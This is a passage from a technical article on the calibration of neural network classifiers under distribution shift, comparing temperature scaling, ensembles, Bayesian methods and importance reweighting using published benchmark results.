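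The method that needs no new labels first estimates accuracy from the network's own confidence and from how often its predictions change under small disturbances. It then sets the temperature so that the mean confidence equals that estimate. On the amazon-ratings graph, the estimate was 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, so the adjustment multiplied the calibration error by five. Bahi reports this failure and calls estimating accuracy without labels the main unsolved problem. Even with a perfect estimate, the method would work fully only if the shift affected all inputs alike. If only half of the accounts have noisy data, the two halves need different temperatures.

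### Newer architectures are better calibrated

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that newer networks did not continue the trend suggested by the 2017 results, in which better networks had worse calibration. The best-calibrated families were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions. Both were also highly accurate, and they stayed better calibrated than older designs after each model received its own temperature.

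Within most families, larger models were more accurate on ordinary test images but still had slightly higher calibration error. On shifted images, larger models were better calibrated. Calibration error still grew with stronger blur, pixelation and compression, but more slowly for the two newer designs than for the others. Minderer and colleagues suggest that for some of these models, the loss of accuracy under shift may now matter more in practice than the loss of calibration.

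It's less clear why the newer designs do better. More pretraining data doesn't seem to explain it. Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and for one of the smaller models the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made models more accurate and worse calibrated, which is consistent with the account of rising confidence. Architecture is the main remaining candidate, though the comparison can't isolate which part of it matters. A new system's calibration therefore needs to be measured directly, because results from one generation of networks have already failed to carry over to the next.

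### Fine-tuned language models repeat the pattern

The overconfidence seen in image networks in 2017 has reappeared in language models. Mattei and Loureiro note that these models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on large amounts of text, but that later fine-tuning with reinforcement learning damages their calibration. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found a similar loss in ordinary fine-tuning on labelled questions. They tracked calibration while training image networks and fine-tuning language models with about eight billion parameters. In each example, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

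After fine-tuning on difficult school science questions, one of the models, Llama3-8B, answered 81% of such questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.172. If nearly all of that calibration error is overconfidence, the model's mean confidence was close to 0.99.

Xie and colleagues propose freezing an early copy of the network, from the point where its ECE was lowest, and training again with two extra penalties. One grows as the new probabilities move away from the frozen copy's. The other compares the new probabilities with ones based on how close each case is to the typical case of each class in the frozen copy's internal features. ECE on the science questions fell from 0.172 to 0.036, with almost no loss of accuracy. With a late copy as the reference, ECE was 0.097, so the benefit depends on the early model's lower confidence as well as the penalties. The main comparison doesn't include temperature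 scaling, which might achieve part of the gain without retraining.

Xie and colleagues also tested calibration on unfamiliar questions. After they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions, its ECE was 0.065 on similar questions, 0.183 on difficult science questions and 0.254 on a set of common-sense questions. Their method reduced these figures to 0.017, 0.093 and 0.125, and accuracy on the difficult questions fell by about two percentage points. The method roughly halved ECE on the unfamiliar questions, but ECE on the common-sense questions was still more than seven times as high as on questions like those used for fine-tuning.

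The effect of temperature is also less predictable in a language model. In a classifier, raising the temperature always spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. A language model applies the temperature separately to each token (roughly, a word), and Mattei and Loureiro constructed a case in which raising it makes the complete text *more* predictable. Their model writes two symbols, each 0 or 1. The first is a 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second symbol is nearly a coin toss, and after a 0 it is almost certainly another 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the model start with 0 more often, and texts that start with 0 hardly vary, so the total uncertainty falls from 1.55 to 1.52 bits. The effect is small and the example artificial, but it means that the guarantees for a single classification don't automatically extend to a sequence of them.

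## Google's 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods under shift

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling only on data like the training data. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind tested whether it still works after the inputs change, and whether other methods work better. They trained classifiers on images, text, advertising records and bacterial DNA, and compared up to seven methods on test data increasingly different from the training data. Their best-known conclusions are that temperature scaling falls behind other methods as the shift grows, and that averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks works best. Both conclusions hold on most of their data, but there are exceptions, and researchers have since found more.

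### The seven methods and their cost

Two of the methods, plain softmax and temperature scaling, use a single network with one set of weights. The other five methods run several versions of the network and average their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

Here $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of version $m$. The methods differ in where the versions come from.

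A *deep ensemble* is the most direct approach. Engineers train the same design several times from scratch, each time on all the training data but from a different random start. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks. (One of them, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had introduced the method with two colleagues in 2017.)

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which makes the network depend less on any single unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off when the network makes predictions. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and averages the predictions.

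*Variational inference* learns a probability distribution over the weights. In the usual version, each weight has its own bell curve with a mean and a spread, and each version of the network is a random draw from all these curves. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $q$ is the learned distribution and $p(\theta)$ is the *prior*, a distribution chosen before seeing any data. The first term rewards weights that fit the training labels. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior, and it stops the spreads from shrinking to zero.

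The last two methods apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The network then computes its internal features once and repeats only the final step, which takes much less computation. In the table, $m$ is the size of the whole network, $d$ is the size of its last layer and $k$ is the number of versions.

| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | $m$ | $m$ |
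| Temperature scaling | $m$ | $m$ |
| Last-layer dropout | $m + (k-1)d$ | $m$ |
| Last-layer variational inference | $m + (k-1)d$ | $m + d$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $km$ | $m$ |
| Variational inference | $km$ | $2m$ |
| Deep ensemble | $km$ | $km$ |

Only the ensemble requires training $k$ networks. It took less computation than dropout at prediction time, though, because Ovadia and colleagues ran each image through the ensemble's ten networks once but through the dropout network 128 times. Both numbers could have been lower, since dropout improved little beyond five runs and the first five networks brought most of the ensemble's gain, although an ensemble of 50 did better than one of five.

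### From rotated digits to unseen bacteria

In the simplest test, Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or shifted them sideways by increasing amounts. For photographs, they used corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). These include noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, and were designed to imitate everyday damage rather than the worst-case changes an attacker might make. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness to them had hardly changed between AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, and the later ResNets. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, producing 80 corrupted copies of each.

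The advertising data came from the company Criteo and contained 37 million records, each with 13 numbers and 26 categories, such as codes for a product or a website. The task was to predict whether a user would click on an ad. To create a shift, the team replaced each category with a random one at a fixed probability. This roughly imitates a live system, where old codes disappear and new ones arrive.

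The text and DNA tests included inputs that belonged to none of the classes the network had learned. One network learned to sort messages from ten internet newsgroups, then received messages from ten other newsgroups and sentences from an unrelated collection. Another learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from short stretches of DNA, then received DNA from 60 other classes. A good method should give low confidence to these inputs. Ovadia and colleagues measured confidence partly with *entropy*, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if every class has an equal share.

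### Results on corrupted photographs

For each test set, the table shows the median ECE over the 80 corrupted copies and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the copies exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
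| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on both sets of images. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the median ECE by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%, so it helped less on the harder corruptions. On ImageNet the reductions were 29% and 21%. However, good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration after deployment. Even with temperature scaling, a CIFAR-10 network with a low ECE on clean photographs had an ECE of 0.18 or more on a quarter of the corrupted copies.

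Without temperature scaling, the ensemble reduced the upper quartile by 62% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet. But temperature scaling did better in the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, which reflects the mildest corruptions, with 0.022 compared to 0.031 for the ensemble.

Dropout's results look almost as good as the ensemble's, except on the Brier score. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the median ECE of plain softmax, so its confidence matched its accuracy better. But its predictions were worse overall, with a median Brier score of 0.754, compared with 0.733 for plain softmax. The ensemble's median Brier score was 0.667. Temperature scaling, which can't change which class comes first, reached 0.726.

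An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer. These were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so size alone probably isn't the reason. (Twice the filters is still a much smaller increase than ten networks.)

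When digits were strongly rotated or shifted, variational inference performed best by a wide margin, although it was the least accurate method on normal digits. The team had to modify the CIFAR-10 network considerably before the method would train even passably, and couldn't get it to work on ImageNet. Digits are a popular first test because they take little compute, but in this comparison the ranking of methods on digits didn't hold on harder tasks.

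### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose five networks classify a blurred photograph as a cat or a dog. Three give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and two give "dog" 0.9. The average for "cat" is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58, so the ensemble is much less confident than any of the five networks. On a sharp photograph, all five might give "cat" 0.9, and the average would also be 0.9.

This works in only one direction. Write $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$, and $\bar{p}_k$ for the average over the networks. Then

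$$\max_k \bar{p}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

The ensemble's confidence can't exceed the mean confidence of its members, and the two are equal only if all members share a top class. Since most networks are overconfident on shifted inputs, lowering confidence usually improves calibration. But if the members are already well calibrated, for example because each was calibrated first, averaging tends to make the ensemble underconfident.

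For the Brier score, the benefit of disagreement is exact. For any single case,

$$\sum_k (\bar{p}_k - y_k)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k (p_{m,k} - y_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k (p_{m,k} - \bar{p}_k)^2$$

The first term on the right is the members' mean score, and the second is the spread of their predictions around the average prediction. If the blurred animal is a cat, the three networks that are right score 0.02 each and the two that are wrong score 1.62 each, so the mean is 0.66. The spread is 0.31, and the ensemble's score is the difference, 0.35.

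An ensemble's average score is never worse than the average score of its members, and all of the gain comes from disagreement. Networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on inputs like the training data, because they were all fitted to the same labels. On other inputs they may disagree, but they can also make the same mistake, because they share a design and a training set. If nearly all the training pictures of ships show blue water, all ten networks may learn to rely on the water, and all ten may give "ship" a probability of 0.9 for a truck in front of a blue wall. The average is then also 0.9, and adding 40 more networks trained on the same pictures won't change it.

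Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a wider range of methods. Their figures show how much of the improvement comes from lower confidence. They report a signed version of ECE, which shows whether confidence is too high or too low and can be used to calculate the mean confidence. The table compares results on clean photographs with results on the most strongly corrupted ones.

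| Method | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Confidence, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.925 | 0.970 | 0.689 | 0.906 | 0.217 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.927 | 0.920 | 0.629 | 0.770 | 0.141 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.733 | 0.808 | 0.075 |
| SWAG | 0.921 | 0.879 | 0.696 | 0.708 | 0.018 |

The single network's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, but its confidence fell by only 6. The ensemble's accuracy fell by 21 points and its confidence by 13, so its confidence tracked its accuracy much better, though still not closely enough. The ensemble's ECE was 0.142 lower than the single network's. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.044 of that difference and lower confidence for 0.098.

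SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) did better still at this level of corruption. It records the weights that a network passes through late in training, fits a bell-shaped distribution to them, and draws versions of the network from that distribution. It took about as long to train as a single network, but it was underconfident on clean photographs, where it was right 92% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. Variational inference took around five times as long to train as a single network and had a worse ECE, 0.268. That contradicts its decent result on CIFAR-10 in 2019 and suggests that the details of the implementation matter a great deal.

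On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, methods that modify only the last layer helped little in either study. In the 2019 comparison, both such methods were slightly worse than plain softmax at the median. Seligmann and colleagues tried the type of Bayesian last layer that Kristiadi and colleagues had used against overconfidence far from the training data, and on strongly corrupted photographs it reduced ECE only from 0.217 to 0.203. A likely reason is that blur and noise distort the features before they reach the last layer. If the features of a blurred cat look just like those of a dog, uncertainty about the final weights won't reveal the problem. On ImageNet, though, last-layer dropout reduced the median ECE about as much as temperature scaling did.

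### Advertising, newsgroups and bacteria

Temperature scaling made results worse on the advertising data. Its median ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.097 for no correction, and its Brier score was also worse. Ovadia and colleagues don't explain this. The network may have been slightly underconfident on ordinary records, so that the fitted temperature came out below 1. That would have raised every confidence, which is the wrong change once shift has made the network overconfident. If so, the safeguard of never allowing a temperature below 1 would have prevented the damage.

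The ensemble wasn't clearly the best method on these data either. Its median ECE was 0.100, no better than plain softmax, and dropout had the lowest at 0.085. The ensemble did have the best median Brier score (0.366, against 0.385 for plain softmax), mainly because of the part of the score that measures calibration, where it stayed ahead at most levels of shift. Its ability to separate likely clicks from unlikely ones declined faster than that of the other methods. When more than 60% of the categories were random, dropout had a better Brier score as well.

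Ensembles were the only method with consistently high entropy on messages from unfamiliar newsgroups. Temperature scaling barely raised entropy. The last-layer methods did worse than plain softmax, with more wrong answers at high confidence. But for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods. This result is of limited use because a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities for every image, including familiar ones.

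The bacteria test was the hardest. The networks correctly identified about 80% of samples from the ten known classes. On a mix of known and unknown bacteria, the ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right. A laboratory that acted on all those answers would have been wrong more than a third of the time. The error rate depends on the share of unknown samples in the mix, because every confident answer about an unknown class counts as an error.

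### Near-exact Bayesian networks

Ensembles, dropout and variational inference can all be seen as rough versions of one calculation. Bayes' rule gives a *posterior*, the distribution over weights after seeing the data, and the ideal prediction averages over all of it:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta, \qquad p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

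If averaging over ten networks works because it approximates this integral, a much better approximation should work better. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior and in the long run visits each region in proportion to its probability. The experiments used 512 of Google's specialised chips, and the work for CIFAR-10 was equal to more than 60 million passes through the training data, enough for about 300,000 ordinary training runs of 200 passes each.

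On clean test data, the near-exact networks beat every alternative in accuracy and log-likelihood, including an ensemble of 50. On the 16 corruptions the Google team used, they came last on both measures, and even a single ordinary network did better when the corruption was strong. On coarsely pixelated images, for example, their accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, worked out the reason. In the standard data set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A weight that only multiplies zero has no effect on the training fit, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Every version of the network that the method draws therefore has random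 weights on the corners. This does no harm until noise or fog brightens the corners of a test image. If $r$ such pixels have the value $v$ and the prior has a standard deviation of $\alpha$, each unit in the first layer receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of $\alpha v \sqrt{r}$. For 100 pixels at 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.2, that is 1.0, which can easily outweigh the input from the digit.

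In a ReLU network, these random contributions don't cancel in the average, as they would in a linear model, because the units output zero for negative inputs.

Black corners are only the simplest example. The same thing happens if any weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data:

$$\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0 \quad \text{for every training input } x$$

Weights in the direction of $c$ then keep their prior distribution. In convolutional networks, which process small patches, the condition applies within a patch. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same value, so the difference between them is close to constant. Noise breaks this regularity, but rotating or stretching an image mostly preserves it, and near-exact networks performed relatively well on rotated or stretched images.

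Ordinary training avoids the problem almost by accident, because it usually includes a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes a weight to zero if the weight doesn't help fit the training data, so the contents of the corners don't affect the network's output. A deep ensemble averages several networks trained this way, and dropout and SWAG also stay close to ordinary training. Without the penalty, the unused weights would keep their random starting values and the protection would be lost.

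Izmailov and colleagues also proposed fixing this with a first-layer prior that has a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. In most of their tests, this prior made the near-exact networks about as robust as deep ensembles. On photographs with altered contrast, however, the near-exact networks were still less accurate than a single network. The experiments used small networks because the method requires too much computation for large ones.

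These results concern accuracy, and calibration looks quite different. Seligmann and colleagues evaluated the same near-exact samples for CIFAR-10. At the strongest corruption, accuracy was only 59%, but mean confidence was 65% and ECE was 0.055, lower than the deep ensemble's 0.075. Their single network also had a worse log-likelihood than the near-exact samples at this level, so that part of the original finding seems to depend on how the single network is trained. The random weights that cause the errors probably also make the sampled networks disagree, which lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction. Even on clean images, the sampled networks' probabilities for the true class vary between nearly 0 and nearly 1 in some test cases, and Izmailov and colleagues point out that a mixture of overconfident networks can still be well calibrated.

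A hospital would have little use for a well-calibrated scanner program that is right 59% of the time if another is right 73% of the time and slightly overconfident. But the result gives reason to doubt that coming close to the exact Bayesian answer makes a method handle shift well. On the strongly corrupted photographs, dropout's predictions were closer to the near-exact Bayesian ones than the ensemble's were, yet dropout had almost twice the ensemble's ECE.

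### Ensembles on shifts nobody designed

Deployed systems rarely meet artificial corruptions such as pixelation at strength five, so Seligmann and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of data sets in which the shift comes from how people gathered the data. The table compares a single network with a deep ensemble on three of them. In the first, networks identify which of 182 animal species a camera trap has photographed, at locations that were not in the training data. In the second, they classify buildings and land use in satellite pictures from other years, and the figures are for the region where they did worst. In the third, they detect toxic online comments, and the figures are for comments that mention the demographic group for which accuracy was lowest.

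| Task | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new locations | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| Satellite pictures, worst region | 0.310 | 0.342 | 0.526 | 0.271 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 0.420 | 0.419 | 0.353 | 0.349 |

The ensemble almost eliminated the calibration error on the animal photographs. On the satellite pictures it halved the error, but its mean confidence was still 61% with an accuracy of only 34%. It did not reduce the error on the comments. The single network's ECE over all comments was only 0.012, so it would have looked well calibrated in a routine check, even though its confidence for one group was 35 points too high.

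Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text networks' predictions differed too little. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and may have ended up with nearly the same solution. This can't be the full explanation, because the image networks also started from a shared pretrained model, with only a new last layer for each, and trained for a similar number of steps, yet their ensembles worked. The team tested only one text architecture, DistilBERT, a compact language model from 2019, so the failure may not be general. It still matters in practice because fine-tuning a shared pretrained model has become the normal way to build a text classifier.

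Variational inference on the last layer alone did help with these shifts. It reduced ECE from 0.140 to 0.097 on the animals and from 0.526 to 0.448 on the satellite pictures. On the comments, it raised accuracy for the worst group from 42% to 54%, but its ECE was no better than the single network's, at 0.362.

SWAG reduced the calibration error for the worst group of comments from 0.353 to 0.197, but it did this by lowering confidence on all comments, which raised the overall ECE from 0.012 to 0.152. Seligmann and colleagues similarly point out that averaging in ensembles makes a model less confident, and that whether this improves calibration depends on how overconfident the model already was.

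### Object detectors whose uncertainty barely moves

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) applied Monte Carlo dropout to three detectors trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on pictures of the same kinds of objects in bad weather and as paintings, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Average precision in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.

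| Detector | Precision, photographs | Precision, tattoos | Entropy, photographs | Entropy, tattoos | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 0.796 | 1.569 | +97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 0.0092 | 0.0112 | +22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 0.094 | 0.125 | +33% |

All three models lost about 70% or more of their precision. Entropy nearly doubled in Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, but rose only a little in the two newer models. YOLOv8x performed worse on sketches than on cartoons, yet its entropy was slightly lower on the sketches. Müller and colleagues also tested a variant that randomly skips whole blocks of the network instead of single units, and its entropy changed in nearly the same way under the shift.

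Only the relative changes in entropy are comparable between detectors. Faster R-CNN's class probabilities sum to one, as in softmax. The other two detectors estimate a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, and their entropy is averaged over all classes, most of which are clear-cut. If one of these detectors gave two of 80 classes a probability of 0.5 and the rest almost zero, its entropy would be only 0.025 bits.

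Other differences may explain part of the contrast. Detectors discard boxes below a confidence threshold, so the average entropy leaves out the most doubtful detections. Müller and colleagues also retrained all of Faster R-CNN with dropout switched on, but only the modified layers of the other two models. If the rest of a network has never adapted to missing units, the random versions of it that dropout produces might differ in less useful ways.

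A detector whose uncertainty rises sharply under shift can still be poorly calibrated. Faster R-CNN's uncertainty rose most on unfamiliar pictures, but with dropout it also had the highest ECE on ordinary photographs, at 0.213, compared with 0.060 for YOLOv8x and 0.088 for RT-DETRx. A threshold set on its confidence would have let through too many wrong boxes even without any shift.

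## Classifiers trained on a biased sample: correction by reweighting

Ensembles and temperature scaling use no information about how the new inputs differ from the training data, but engineers often have some. They may know that most of their data came from one hospital, or they can collect thousands of unlabelled inputs from the deployed system. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, used such unlabelled inputs to recalibrate networks without new labels, by giving more weight to labelled training cases that resemble the new inputs. Their results with exactly known weights were very different from those with estimated weights.

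### Why weighting works

Suppose 90% of the training data come from group A and 10% from group B, but the two groups are equally common in deployment. Predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 95% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. As with the roadside camera in December, the change in the mix of groups alone lowers the accuracy of these predictions, here from 91.5% to 77.5%.

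To correct the estimate, engineers can weight each labelled case by its group's share of deployment cases divided by its share of the training sample. Cases from A get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and cases from B get 0.5/0.1 = 5. Among 1,000 labelled predictions from the training mix, 855 of the 900 in A and 60 of the 100 in B are right. The weighted number of right answers is 855 × 0.556 + 60 × 5 = 775. The weights add up to 1,000, so the estimated accuracy is 77.5%. This matches the accuracy in deployment, although no label came from deployment.

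The same thing works for any loss $\ell(x, y)$. Let $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the ratio of the input densities in deployment and training. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \sum_y \int \ell(x,y)\,P(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)\,dx = \sum_y \int \ell(x,y)\,P(y \mid x)\,w(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,\ell]$$

The last step is valid only under covariate shift, because it uses the same $P(y \mid x)$ for both distributions. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weighting the training loss in this way in 2000, and *importance weighting* is still the standard remedy. Pampari and Ermon apply it to the calibration step, so the temperature minimises a weighted NLL:

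$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i} w(x_i)\,\log\,\text{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

With enough data, reweighting does not change the best fit for a model flexible enough to represent the true $P(y \mid x)$, because the same fit is best for every mix of inputs. Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, is rarely that flexible, so the best temperature depends on the mix.

If a case's chance of entering the training set depends only on its input, its weight is inversely proportional to that chance. Here a case from A was nine times as likely to enter as one from B, so B's weight is nine times A's.

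Weighting corrects confidence only on average. The recalibrated confidence of about 0.78 is too high for one group and too low for the other, as happens when a single temperature is used for both clear and foggy road signs. If the system can identify which group a case belongs to, it is better to calibrate each group separately, and the calibration then stays correct when the proportions of the groups change again.

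### The cost of large weights

The weighted estimate relies heavily on the 100 cases from B. A common formula for the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.31 + 100 \times 25} \approx 360$$

If B had made up only 1% of the training data, its weight would be 50, and 1,000 weighted cases would give about as much information as 40 unweighted ones. One more wrong answer in B would lower the estimated accuracy by five percentage points.

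A compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With an exponent of 0.5, the weights in the original example become 0.75 and 2.24, and the 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of 800. But the estimated accuracy is 86%, which is still far too high. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best exponent depends on things engineers don't know, such as the severity of the shift and the amount of noise.

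Weights can grow without limit even if no group is missing from the training sample. If an input has a standard normal distribution in training and its mean is one standard deviation higher in deployment, the weight is $e^{x - 1/2}$, which is 1.6 at $x = 1$ and 90 at $x = 5$. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) studies how to estimate such weights.

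Suppose instead that a fifth of the deployed cases come from a group C that is absent from the training data, and the rest are split evenly between A and B. The weighted estimate for A and B is still 77.5%, but the classifier's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on its accuracy on C.

### Estimating the weights with a second classifier

Nobody knows the density of photographs, so engineers usually train a second classifier, a *discriminator*, to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Let $\eta(x)$ be its probability that $x$ is new. By Bayes' rule,

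$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}} \cdot \frac{\eta(x)}{1 - \eta(x)}$$

With 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs, group A contains 900 old and 500 new, so the correct $\eta$ is 500/1,400 = 0.357 and the weight is 0.56. Group B contains 100 old and 500 new, so the correct $\eta$ is 0.833 and the weight is 5.

The discriminator must be calibrated too. If it is overconfident and gives 0.95 for group B, the weight becomes 19. *KMM-CP* (2026), which uses the same weights for conformal prediction, warns that they are sensitive to the discriminator's calibration and unstable when old and new inputs barely overlap. It chooses weights that make the average features of the old inputs match those of the new ones, which requires no discriminator.

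Pampari and Ermon kept the discriminator but gave it features from a late layer of the network instead of pixels. Old and new images overlap more there, so the weights are less extreme. But the weights can't reflect changes that those features don't capture.

### What reweighting recovered

Pampari and Ermon ran controlled tests on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, changing how common each class was. In one test, the ratio of the two classes was 1 to 4 in training and 4 to 1 in deployment, so the exact weights were 4 for the first class and 0.25 for the second. They trained LeNet-5, a small network, on 70% of the biased sample and used the other 30% for calibration. The table shows ECE on the deployment mix.

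| Training ratio | Deployment ratio | No calibration | Ordinary temperature | Weighted temperature | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 4:1 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 2:5 | 3:4 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5:1 | 1:3 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 2:3 | 5:1 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

With exact weights, old labels were almost as useful as new ones. The last row has a large shift but little calibration error, perhaps because its two classes are easy to tell apart. In the data set's usual numbering, those classes are frogs and trucks, while the classes in the first row are birds and horses.

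Changing the class ratio is label shift, though Pampari and Ermon call it covariate shift, and their exact weights depend on the class rather than the image. For clear photographs the two kinds of shift are nearly the same. The tests therefore confirm that weighting works in the easy case, where the weights are known. When they added random noise to the weights, calibration could become worse than with no correction. With very few calibration cases, weighting could also do worse than ordinary temperature scaling.

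They then estimated the weights with a discriminator on 20 pairs of real image collections. The collections included Amazon product pictures and webcam pictures of the same kinds of objects, two sets of handwritten digits, and everyday objects in art, clip art and photographs. They tested temperature scaling and *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic regression to the network's outputs. Averaging their published ECE figures over the 20 pairs gives the following.

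| Data used for calibration | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Old labels, unweighted | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| Old labels, weighted | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| New labels | 0.040 | 0.057 |

Weighting improved Platt scaling on 18 of the 20 pairs but temperature scaling on only 11. Unweighted Platt scaling made calibration worse on average, so much of the gain from weighting came from undoing that damage. Each weighted method outperformed the uncalibrated classifier on 13 pairs.

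The results also varied widely between pairs. For a network trained on webcam pictures and tested on Amazon's, ordinary temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.045 to 0.136, and weighting lowered it to 0.039. With the two collections swapped, weighting raised ECE from 0.045 to 0.081. Pampari and Ermon suspect that the discriminator overfitted because the webcam collection was too small. Without new labels, an engineer couldn't have known whether weighting would lower ECE or raise it.

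### A 2026 method that avoids weights

Weighting tries to make the whole distribution of old inputs match the new one. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, show that calibration needs much less. Let $S$ be the confidence and $c(x)$ the true probability that the predicted class is right for input $x$. If covariate shift holds, accuracy at a given confidence stays the same exactly when

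$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[c(X) \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[c(X) \mid S = s]$$

In the example with groups A and B, at a confidence of 0.9, the left side is 0.915 and the right side is 0.775. If the classifier had been right 80% of the time in both groups, the two sides would be equal for any mix of the groups. So covariate shift doesn't always harm calibration, but it does when inputs with the same confidence have different chances of being classified correctly and their proportions change.

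Dong and colleagues turn this condition into a training penalty. They add a second output to the network and train it on the old labels to estimate $c(x)$. They group old and new inputs by confidence and penalise the network if the average estimate differs between old and new inputs in the same group. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of other methods, including TransCal, an importance-weighting method from 2020.

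| Training images → new images | Network | No calibration | Temperature scaling | TransCal | Expectation consistency | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other digits → MNIST digits | LeNet-5 | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| Other digits → house numbers | LeNet-5 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
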